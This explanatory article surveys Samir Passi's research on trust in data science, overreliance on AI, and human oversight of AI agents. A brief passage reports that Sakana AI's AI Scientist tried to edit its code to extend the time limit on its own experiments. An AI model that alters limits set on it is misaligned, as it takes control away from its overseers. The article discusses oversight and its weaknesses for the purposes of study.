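# Samir Passi on trust in AI and human oversight

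## How data science teams decide what to trust

Samir Passi is a social scientist who studies how people build, use and supervise artificial intelligence (AI). According to UC Irvine's profile *Samir Passi*, he trained as an engineer, took a research master's in the social study of science and technology at Maastricht University, and worked with a digital humanities group in Amsterdam before joining Cornell University. At Cornell he did ethnography (research by joining a group and watching it work) among professional data analysts. He later studied overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers from AI, at Microsoft. The research institute Data & Society (2026) lists him as an affiliate and as an AI researcher contracted to Microsoft through the staffing firm KForce.

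Passi argues, mostly in work with co-authors, that a system's accuracy alone does not determine whether people will trust it or whether they should. People come to trust a system through work they do together, and they can end up trusting the wrong things. Users therefore need help telling good answers from bad, and people who supervise AI need knowledge, access and authority that only the system's makers and the supervisors' own employers can give them.

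Trust is the attitude of a person or group that considers a system, a number or a result dependable. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting what an AI system produces and acting on it. A clerk who distrusts a program may still rely on it because the job requires it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses "human oversight" to mean supervising an AI system so that people can recognise its failures and deal with them. One common arrangement is a human in the loop, a person who reviews, approves or corrects the system's work. An AI agent turns a user's goal into a plan and carries it out with tools such as code, files and web browsers. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks of an agent and what it does.

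Passi's early fieldwork was about predictive models, not chatbots or agents. A predictive model is a statistical procedure, or algorithm, fitted to past records so that it can estimate something not yet known, such as whether a customer will leave.

### Rules and judgement

Textbooks present an algorithm as a fixed sequence of steps, but applying one to real records requires choices that the steps leave open. *Data Vision* (Passi and Jackson, 2017) describes students discovering this. One of the two researchers joined a graduate machine-learning class of about 80 people, and both followed three workshops on the computer analysis of literature, each with nine to thirteen participants. In the class, the instructor grouped eight unlabelled dots by distance without difficulty. In the workshops, participants tried to extract the characters' speech from 131 English Gothic novels with a script that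 cut the text at every quotation mark. For almost half the novels, the script returned an odd number of pieces, which looked like an error because quotation marks come in pairs. Eventually a student saw that *n* marks cut a text into *n* + 1 pieces, so odd numbers were right and even ones were suspect. The novels with even numbers turned out to contain scanning errors and unusual ways of marking speech, and the session ended without a reliable script. Passi and Jackson call such work "rule-based" rather than "rule-bound", because the method guides analysts but they must still judge when and how it fits. To the possible objection that these were just beginners' mistakes, they reply that learning to recognise such mistakes is a large part of training, though they grant that a classroom is only one step in it.

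### A model that was wrong seven times in ten

In a company, the people who must make these judgements have different jobs and goals. From June to November 2017, Passi worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. He had told its staff that he was there to study them. The company owned more than 100 businesses, and a central team of eight to eleven people built models for them. He conducted over 50 interviews and took more than 400 pages of notes.

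In *Trust in Data Science*, Passi and Jackson (2018) sort the doubts Passi met among data science teams into four tensions. The first was over numbers, because a performance score looked definite but meant different things to different teams. The second was over intuition, because staff were reassured by results that matched their experience but also wanted to learn something new from a model. The third was over data, which was often incomplete or of uncertain origin. The fourth was over models, which staff doubted when nobody could explain how they had produced a particular result.

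One project illustrates the first two. DeltaTribe (a pseudonym, like all the names in these papers) sold online customer-management services to clinics and car businesses, and wanted to know which customers were about to cancel. Two data scientists each built a model. One used two years of monthly subscription records and scored about 20%. The other used daily records of customer activity, which the company overwrote each day, and scored about 30%. The team called this figure accuracy, but by the paper's definition it was the share of customers flagged as likely to leave who did leave, which statisticians call precision. The director of data science was disappointed, and a business analyst at DeltaTribe had been hoping for 80 or 90%.

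The scores never improved, but the team came to see them differently. Its members began to argue that people cancel for reasons no dataset records, such as an order from the boss, and that a few correct predictions were better than none. They stopped labelling customers as leavers or stayers and instead ranked them by estimated probability of leaving. The director said the purpose was to "deemphasize the 30%" and ask how a low score could still be useful.

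On 9 June the team presented the results to two DeltaTribe analysts, along with a list of the factors that had weighed most in the models. Within minutes both analysts called the results useful. They were persuaded by the list; in the hour-long meeting, the performance figures came up once and nobody inspected an individual customer's account. When the director asked whether the list matched their gut feeling, one answered, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on." The other asked why a factor that DeltaTribe thought important was not in the top ten. The project manager replied that the business might already be acting on that factor, which would have lowered its weight. The analysts agreed to run a pilot to see whether the predictions reduced cancellations.

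Passi and Jackson describe the doubt in such meetings as focused. People question one item, such as a score or a missing factor, while taking much else for granted, which lets them agree on a next step without agreeing that the model is right. This is a fair account of how the pilot came about, but it is worrying. A factor that matched expectations counted in the model's favour, and one that did not could be treated as a discovery, so almost no list of factors could have counted against the model. In another project, however, business staff rejected a model because its results matched everything they already knew.

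The argument that 30% is better than nothing is also incomplete. Whether it is better than picking names at random depends on how many customers leave anyway, and Passi and Jackson do not give that rate. Explaining what he wanted, DeltaTribe's chief technology officer gave the example of 500 likely leavers among 2,700 customers contacted in a month. If those numbers were real, a random pick from that group would be right about 19% of the time, so the better model would be of some use and the weaker one of almost none.

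He and the data scientists also wanted different things from the model. He cared first about sensitivity, the share of all leavers that the model identifies, and was content to improve precision later. The data scientists tuned for specificity, the share of staying customers that the model correctly does not flag, so that nobody would waste effort on them. They believed this served both of his aims. But for any given model, a stricter cut-off that flags fewer stayers will generally miss more leavers, the error he most wanted to avoid. Passi and Jackson do not report how the pilot turned out.

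### From a business goal to a credit score

At DeltaTribe the thing to be predicted was at least clear. In another of the company's projects, staff had to decide that too. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, follow a subsidiary, CarCorp, that collected the details of people with poor or thin credit who wanted a car loan. It sold these "leads" to car dealers. The goal moved through several versions:

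1. CarCorp wanted dealers to keep buying, and took better leads to be the way to keep them.
2. Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some pointed to salary, others to whether the dealer had the desired car in stock. They settled on whether the person could get financing.
3. Dealers had different approval rules, so this came to mean financing from a particular dealer. The task was now to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend.
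4. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said that matching was impossible without those records. The analysts turned to credit scores, which they knew mattered to dealers.
5. CarCorp could not lawfully obtain exact scores without each applicant's consent. It had approximate ranges for about 100,000 people, a tenth of its leads, and its suppliers drew the ranges differently. Market analysis and office wisdom held that approval became much likelier above 500. The task became to predict whether a person's score was above or below that line.

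Each step was a reasonable response to an obstacle, but the last one also changed who might get a loan offer. Under matching, nearly every applicant had some chance of reaching a dealer, because the system would look for the dealer most likely to say yes. Under the 500 rule, people below the line might reach no dealer at all, even though some dealers may have lent to similar people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was the fairer design. A system that learns from dealers' past decisions also learns their prejudices, and a plain threshold might put applicants in front of dealers who would otherwise have passed them over. The better choice depends on whether one cares more about widening access to loans or about correcting bias among lenders.

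The staff did not debate this. They discussed the cost of data, the overlapping ranges and the model's performance. Passi and Barocas argue that fairness checks that start with a finished model come too late, because the choice of what to predict has already determined much of how fair the model is. They give the example of policing, where developers often use arrests as a stand-in for crime. If the police arrest one group more readily, a model trained on arrests learns that bias, and testing it against more arrest records will not reveal it.

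The CarCorp case supports the argument about timing better than it supports any claim about harm. The model did barely better than a coin flip, largely because so many applicants had credit scores between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff. Free tax statistics by postal area did not help. The team considered buying credit data but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first, and decided against it. Two months later the project stopped. When asked why it had failed, a business analyst said that people with bad credit are hard to tell apart, since there are thousands of ways to end up with it. By then he was judging the project by the credit-score cutoff, and his answer did not mention the original question of what makes a good lead.

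### Who decides that a system works

*Trust in Data Science* almost certainly describes the same lending project as *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, under other pseudonyms, since several dated remarks appear in both papers nearly word for word. It adds an episode that the other paper leaves out. The data scientist raised his model's score to 76% by deleting everyone in the 476 to 525 range, then presented the result to the business team. He had used a neural network, a kind of model whose individual decisions are very hard to explain, and he thought explaining them was "not that important". The director proposed "implicit trust" followed by "explicit verification", meaning they would run a pilot and call the project a failure if the pilot failed. The business team refused even the pilot. Its project manager complained that they had been shown figures and, in effect, asked whether they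 liked them.

One group of business staff agreed to test a model that was right three times in ten, while another refused to test one that was right 76% of the time. The comparison is rough because the teams and tasks differed, and the 76% overstated how well the model would do in practice, where applicants would still arrive with scores near 500. The lending team also disliked the numbers. Still, the DeltaTribe analysts had a list of factors they could check against their own experience, and the lending team had nothing similar. This fits Passi and Jackson's claim that confidence in a model depends on some understanding of how it works as well as on its score. The director's plan also had a problem, because the test that would have shown whether the model deserved trust could not start until people trusted it a little.

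Data scientists do not decide alone whether a system works. Passi and Jackson call the decision to deploy a system a "negotiated outcome" and distinguish two kinds of checking that inform it. Technical staff retrace the procedure and reproduce the result, while managers, analysts and others ask whether the result makes sense for the business. Reputation sometimes replaced both checks, as when business staff accepted results because a senior analyst had produced them. *Making data science systems work*, a later article by Passi and Sengers (2020), also examines who decides that a system works.

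Passi's fieldwork is good evidence of how trust develops. He was present when a poor score came to be seen as acceptable, whereas a survey would probably have recorded only that the analysts found the model useful. The fieldwork cannot show how often this happens. Passi and Jackson say that their two cases are typical of what he saw, but he saw only one company, and they expect the pattern to vary with data scientists' standing in a firm. His double role also limited what he heard, because business staff were reluctant to criticise the data team to someone they regarded as a member of it. The fieldwork also cannot show whether the trust was deserved. That would take results from the pilots, or access to the data and code, which the company did not allow the researchers to copy.

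*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) offers some later evidence of how far the pattern extends. The researchers interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, recruited through their own professional networks. These data scientists also described changing what they predicted to suit the data they had. Guerdan and colleagues class CarCorp's switch to credit scores as "swapping", one of five common strategies they identify. The interviewees considered whether a variable measured what it was supposed to, but they were more willing to compromise on that than on predictive performance, for which several had a fixed minimum. One interviewee, who was building a tool to mark school essays out of six, had adopted the field's most prominent measure of performance, but found that the model that did best on it never awarded a six. Some students would submit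 an essay thirty times or more rather than accept a lower mark.

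## When a user should accept an AI's answer

At Microsoft, Passi studied how users decide whether to use an AI's answer. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) reviewed about 60 papers on how people come to accept wrong answers. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, March 2024) reviewed about 50 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images.

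The goal in both reports is appropriate reliance, which means that users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Increasing trust is not enough, because a user who trusts a system more will tend to accept more of its mistakes along with its good answers. Policymakers and companies also count on users to catch those mistakes, and Passi and Vorvoreanu call users "the last line of defense". Generative AI makes mistakes harder to catch. The same request can produce different answers, and a chatbot may abandon a correct answer when the user asks whether it is sure. Chatbots also produce long, fluent text in seconds, and readers often take length, fluency and speed as signs of accuracy.

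In their reports, Passi and colleagues also list "product abandonment" among the harms of misplaced reliance, since people who start with wrong ideas about a system may later lose trust in it and stop using it. Microsoft sells AI, so that harm falls mainly on the company. Its interest and the user's mostly coincide, because a customer who acts on a bad answer may well leave. They conflict when checking makes a product slower or less pleasant, as several of the remedies below do.

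### Four outcomes and two rates

Accepting a right output is correct AI reliance, and rejecting a wrong one is correct self-reliance. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Passi and colleagues measure the two good outcomes as the percentage of right outputs that the user accepts and the percentage of wrong outputs that the user rejects.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, and 80 are correct. One user accepts them all. Another checks them, catches most of the errors, and mistakenly rejects a few correct ones.

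| | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 15 |
| Correct AI reliance | 100% | 90% |
| Correct self-reliance | 0% | 75% |

The first user spends no time checking and loses no good answers, but acts on 20 bad ones. The second acts on only five bad ones, but has to read everything closely and find another answer to 23 questions, eight of which the AI had answered correctly. The second user makes 87 sound decisions and the first makes 80. But a very suspicious user who rejected 19 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones would make only 69, fewer than the user who never checks. Checking is less likely to increase the number of sound decisions when the AI is more accurate. If 99 answers in 100 are right, a user who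 catches the one error but rejects two good answers does worse than one who accepts everything. This count treats all mistakes as equal, though, and a wrong drug dose does far more harm than rewriting a good paragraph.

For a combined score, the 2024 report turns to "Appropriateness of Reliance", a measure from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. It describes the measure as a single value that reaches 1 when both rates are 100%. In the original it is a pair of numbers, with no rule for merging them, and each number covers fewer cases than Microsoft's rates do. Schemmer and colleagues have people answer alone, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They define:

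- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

They leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given that answer anyway. Suppose the checker had got 60 of the 80 questions right alone, and accepted the AI's answer on those 60 and on 12 of the other 20. Correct AI reliance is still 90%, but relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Microsoft's rate overstates how well people rely on AI when they mostly accept what they already believed. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) lists whether to include these cases among the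 major disagreements in the field, and results that treat them differently are hard to compare.

Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately also shows effects that a single score could hide. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. With highlights, relative AI reliance rose from about 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance barely changed (72% and 69%). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance.

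For practical use, the 2024 report recommends a simpler test of whether the person and AI together do better than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues apply the same standard, and their participants failed it because, even with highlights, they were not significantly more accurate after advice than before.

### Judging the result or the decision

So far, this report has judged users by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it with an example that the Microsoft report quotes. A person has been right 60% of the time at some task, and an AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure, accepts the AI's answer, and gets the one in 100,000 that is wrong. Under outcome grading this counts as overreliance, even though accepting the answer was clearly sensible. Under strategy-graded reliance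 the person acted well, because a user should accept when the AI is likely to do better than the user would and reject when it is likely to do worse.

Fok and Weld object to outcome grading because nobody can apply it until the result is known, and because it can give identical decisions opposite grades. For example, two loan applicants may have the same records and get the same prediction from the AI. If one repays and the other defaults, outcome grading counts accepting the prediction as right in one case and wrong in the other.

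Passi and colleagues add two difficulties that matter more for generative AI. First, many outputs are partly correct. A summary with nine accurate points and one invented point fits none of the four cases, and the sensible response is to fix it. Second, there may be no known correct answer to compare the output with. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) similarly allows that there may be no single objectively correct answer when the advice is personal or moral.

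The Microsoft authors therefore think strategy grading may suit generative AI better, but it solves less than they suggest. The 99.999% accuracy figure can only come from past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Someone must also mark the partly correct answers, and where a request has no correct answer, there is no accuracy to estimate. A user with a new kind of request rarely has such a figure.

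A user also cannot learn from past accuracy which answers to doubt. As Fok and Weld note, someone who always defers to the more accurate party will never be more accurate than that party. To do better, the user must know something about the case at hand, like a photographer who overrides automatic exposure in snow. Strategy grading is useful because it draws attention to this knowledge, which the Microsoft reports call a mental model. A mental model is the user's understanding of what a system does well and where it fails.

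### Remedies and how they backfire

The 2024 report sorts the remedies for overreliance into explanations, expressions of uncertainty and cognitive forcing functions. Its evidence comes from language models several generations old, but can be partly checked against later experiments.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets the user verify the answer. For example, if an AI reports that a maze has a way out, the user can check this quickly if the AI also draws the path, but must otherwise solve the maze or trust the AI. A list of the factors that weighed most in a prediction, like the one that persuaded DeltaTribe's analysts, doesn't allow such a check. In the 29 earlier results that Fok and Weld tabulate, only five involved explanations that allowed verification, and those five are also the only clear cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either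 alone. The match is only suggestive, because Fok and Weld classified the results themselves after they had been published. The effort of checking seems to matter most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less work than doing the task.

Background explanations add facts from outside the model's training data. If a chatbot names Johnny Cash as a Canadian singer, a note that he was American exposes the mistake. In an experiment by Goyal and colleagues that Passi and colleagues cite, people who had such notes agreed with wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for people without them. The notes also made people more confident in their own judgement, even when the notes were wrong.

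In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when they noticed that an explanation contradicted itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. When most advice is right, anything that makes people more compliant will raise the overall appropriate reliance score, which is a good reason to report how often people accept right advice and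 override wrong advice separately.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates explanations from the evidence behind them. People reported relying on the AI less if they used the evidence in their decisions, and more if they used its explanations. These are correlations, and wary people may be more likely to look at evidence.

Designers use expressions of uncertainty to show users which parts of an AI's answer to check. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability. Designers can highlight the improbable ones. When people used a language model to research cars, such highlights more than doubled their accuracy, mainly where the model had erred. In a study of code completion by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Passi and colleagues also cite, programmers did no better with these highlights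 than without them. An improbable token is often just one of several good ways to write a line. Highlighting the tokens that a programmer would probably need to edit did help, because it pointed to something the programmer could act on. Programmers with these highlights finished faster, made more targeted changes and wrote code that passed more tests.

A system can also express doubt in words. Kim, Vorvoreanu and colleagues found that first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance without removing it. People became more accurate, but they took longer and had less confidence in the system, which is a drawback where users already trust it too little. Models' stated confidence also matched their accuracy poorly, so they could sound confident when they were wrong. Even good confidence scores may not be enough, because a user who sees two answers marked 80% cannot tell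 from the scores which one is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which scores brought users' trust into line with the system's accuracy but did not improve their decisions.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three designs: a permanent disclaimer, highlights on uncertain tokens, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the trial had 400 participants, who answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. All three designs reduced overreliance in at least some settings. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Participants' confidence generally rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the AI than when they had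 made the right one.

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a user's routine acceptance of an answer and makes them think about it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. For generative AI, Passi and colleagues suggest showing a model's critique of its own output, or questions beside the answer. For example, a system might display a question about when technology stocks might not give the highest returns next to the statement that they do. These functions require extra effort, and users who see more faults may start rejecting good answers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people often disliked the most effective versions most.

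*AI Watchdog* rates forcing functions as more reliable than explanations in one-off decisions. But it cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent, and three forcing functions failed to reduce the AI's influence. They failed especially with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those who most need the interruption.

### Who is reading the explanation

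The same explanation can also mislead different people for different reasons. In *The Who in XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared 96 undergraduates on an AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in plain English, another only announced each move, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers, which were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including how intelligent and understandable they seemed, and explained their rankings in writing.

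Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. The AI students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, yet they rated it more intelligent. Many believed they could use the figures to find faults, although the figures could not show why the program chose a move. The workers without AI training preferred the announcing robot to the numerical one on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear favourite among the three. Some of them were impressed by the numerical robot's obscurity. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

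Ehsan and colleagues call this "unwarranted faith in numbers". The finding suggests that technical training alone does not protect people from overreliance. However, the experiment measured participants' impressions, and they did not have to accept or reject advice. The students, who were all on one course, and the online workers were similar in age and level of education, but they may also have differed in ways other than AI knowledge.

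### Microsoft's 2025 framework

By 2025 Passi and his colleagues had turned this research into instructions for product teams. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* applies to products whose output draws on a reliable source, such as a company database or web search results. Teams begin with questions about three risk factors:

- **AI mistakes:** "What types of mistakes can be present in AI responses?" Teams also ask how often mistakes occur and how hard they are to detect. Rare mistakes may be harder to spot.
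- **Impact of overreliance:** Teams list the harm that could follow when users accept faulty responses, such as wrong decisions or security breaches. The harm may differ between uses and rises with the stakes.
- **User characteristics:** "How does overreliance risk and impact differ across user groups?" People who are new to a task, lack expertise or have high trust in AI are at greater risk.

Teams then imagine a news headline that would follow if users relied on the product too much, such as "Company Loses Millions After Relying on Faulty GenAI Product Data."

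To reduce the risk, teams pursue three design goals: "Create realistic mental models", "Signal to users when to verify" and "Facilitate verification". The first covers what the system can do, what mistakes it makes and roughly how it works. The second includes expressions of uncertainty and cognitive forcing functions, and the third includes sources and explanations. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) derived the goals from obstacles they had seen in several studies.

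The framework's goals fit the evidence fairly well. Making answers easy to verify has the best support, and Microsoft asks teams to test every remedy on real users because so many backfire. It warns that merely showing sources can increase trust. But Microsoft sets no level of overreliance at which a team should hold a product back, so a team can follow every step, find that users still accept many wrong answers, and release the product anyway. The framework also depends on users having a chance to check, and Microsoft notes that the risk is higher when an AI can act before the user has reviewed the planned action.

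## What a person needs in order to oversee an AI agent

An agent may have changed files or placed an order before anyone looks, so its supervisor has to judge what it did as well as what it produced. In his sole-authored position paper *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* (September 2025), Passi argues that people cannot currently oversee agents effectively. He attributes this to the goal-plan-execution gap, the difficulty of observing agents, and the fact that judging an agent's decisions depends on the setting. Passi and Singh develop the argument with fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They reach a slightly milder conclusion, calling oversight "exceptionally challenging" for users at present, and they set out what would have to change.

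An agent may misread the goal when it makes its plan, and its steps may then depart from the plan. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system for running whole research projects, with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, although it should have made the experiments faster.

People have long delegated actions to machines, as when a seat belt restrains a passenger. Passi and Singh argue that the user of an agent also delegates discretion, the judgement about which procedure to follow. The distinction is not sharp, since a navigation app, one of their examples of the older kind of delegation, also chooses the route. But an agent has far more procedures to choose from, and it can change procedures partway through a task. An overseer therefore needs to check whether the agent chose the right commands,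 as well as whether they ran without error.

### Why a pause button is not enough

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge: the user has a realistic mental model of the agent and knows what its controls are for.
- Observation: the user can see and interpret the agent's steps, assumptions and use of tools, as well as its final output.
- Control: the user can direct the work, for example by limiting the agent's tools and data or forbidding certain actions.
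- Intervention: the user can pause, redirect, undo or shut down the work before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. Suppose a scientist with a pause button is supervising an agent that must average the walking speeds of a group of flies. If the log scrolls past too fast to read, she has no reason to press the button. If she can read it but doesn't know why her field measures each fly separately, a line saying the agent will use one fly to represent the group will look harmless. If she stops the run but has no way to forbid that shortcut, the next run may repeat it.

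The builders of the agents that Passi and Singh observed had put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done, and the market rewards products that finish a job without interruptions. The timing of a prompt also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a single command, and that an approval request that arrives after an irreversible action "is notification rather than control".

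Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, require that an overseer have enough power to affect the outcome, suitable access to knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two requirements largely overlap with the four conditions above. Those conditions don't include self-control or intentions, which matter because an overseer under pressure to approve everything could let errors through despite having full knowledge and a working stop button. Passi and Singh address such pressure only later, in their advice to employers.

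### Auditing afterwards

The biology laboratory was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. One task used video of fruit flies walking while a small light turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare movement with the light on and off. The laboratory normally averaged each fly's speeds first, then averaged across the flies.

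The agent produced a tidy file with figures that fell within the team's margin of error, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed its method, they found that it had duplicated the data from one fly with an unusually well-labelled track to represent all the others. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed. The project's lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

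For example, suppose five flies average 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 millimetres per second with the light on. The group average is 10, and so is the third fly's. An agent that copies the third fly's data five times gets the right average, but if it had copied the first fly's data, it would have got 4. The copied data also make the flies look identical, even though the fastest was four times as fast as the slowest. A biologist needs that variation to tell whether the light affected most of the flies or only a few.

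The case shows that checking an output can miss a bad method, but it does not quite show that somebody must read the log. The team could have run the same task on several groups of flies, and one fly would probably not have matched the average of every group. But this works only in a test where the team already knows the right answers. A scientist using an agent on new data doesn't know them and can only check the method.

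Checking an agent's method takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Epperson and colleagues asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, a general-knowledge question: which two birthplaces of American presidents within the United States are farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read. Even someone who reads such a log in full may not learn why the system chose a particular tool or relaxed a constraint.

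In 2026, Passi and Singh called an agent's own account of its work "a poor, if not harmful, substitute for reliable auditability". Relying on such accounts could save time, but they get longer as the work gets more complex, and they can be wrong or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. Microsoft's 2024 report on appropriate reliance had recommended showing users a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out step by step.

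The change of view is sensible but incomplete. Passi and Singh describe chain of thought as an explanation that a model produces after the fact, but the term usually refers to text that it generates on the way to an answer. Their objection applies more strongly to the after-the-fact explanation, because text generated during the work may contain clues that a later account leaves out. They also recommend a feature that would let users click on part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. A log of commands records what happened, but the reasoning has the weaknesses they describe, so showing the two side by side could lead users to trust the reasoning more than they should.

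### Watching and steering

Auditing can come too late to prevent harm, which is the argument for monitoring an agent while it runs. But the overseer then has less time to read the same mass of information. Passi and Singh therefore want builders to show a few cues that reveal a failure while the user can still act on it.

Their example is another fly task, in which the agent had to label each moment of a leg's movement as "swing" (in the air) or "stance" (on the ground). Ryo began with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If not, something has already gone wrong. A second plot showed the leg's smoothed speed, with a dotted line at 20. The leg counted as moving above the line and planted below it. Ryo accepted that a trained classifier might also work, but he could check this threshold by eye. Shaded areas marked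 when the fly was walking, because the labels are meaningless when it grooms itself or stands still.

These plots are good cues, but the team examined the results after running the agents rather than watching them continuously. The example therefore shows what a monitor might look for, but not whether anyone could do it live. Ryo also described an error that would not show up in the plots. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting can attach every label one frame too early or too late. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible, with the legs alternating.

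Steering happens before the run and includes configuration, such as restricting folders or setting a budget, and guidance, such as revising the plan with the agent or supplying part of the solution. Members of the laboratory argued over how much guidance to give. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, asked, "What would we call cheating?" She worried that a maximal prompt might "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would only have to assemble it.

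If ordinary users say little, the agent has to guess at the method, but if they spell everything out, they do much of the work themselves. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run. Configuration is more reliable than guidance because it need not depend on the agent following instructions. For example, an agent that has no access to a folder cannot delete it. But the agent must not be able to change the limit, as Sakana AI's agent could with its time limit.

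### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how people oversee agents in their daily work. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each. All used coding agents at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Like the researchers, 12 worked at Microsoft, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential projects.

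Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight work in their interviews. In "a priori control", developers set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, though some accepted the default settings. In "co-planning", they drafted a plan with the agent and split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately. These two forms together roughly match what Passi and Singh call steering. The other two were real-time monitoring and post hoc review, or checking the work afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that their questions about work before, during and after a run helped to produce these categories.

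Developers rarely monitored agents live. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did skimmed it. They noticed problems from rough signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One found that an agent could not be corrected after it went wrong and had to restart it with a new prompt.

Review took up most of the discussion. One developer read and approved every line of code for a large system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the code was unfamiliar, and because each time an agent fixed one fault it might change something else, so developers felt they had to read everything again. They had adopted four shortcuts:

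1. They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
2. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
3. They skimmed outputs, summaries and explanations for anything odd.
4. They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers.

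Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations because nobody has time to inspect everything, but their interviews could not show how many errors the shortcuts miss. The fruit-fly result passed its test too, and two agents can make the same mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising agents, provides more direct evidence. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially, so a developer's feeling of having checked enough is a poor guide to whether they have.

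Agents now take on much longer jobs than these developers gave them in 2025. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and quick. Skipping it is riskier in a longer run, where an early mistake has more time to spread, but few people will watch a screen for hours. The review shortcuts probably suit long runs better than live monitoring does, because a longer run leaves more to read. Splitting work into small pieces kept reviews manageable, and a user who hands over a whole project loses that benefit. Some complaints may be out of date, such as one developer's remark that agents began "doing random things" after half an hour or so. The participants were heavy users at well-resourced companies, and the researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

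### Who chooses the cues

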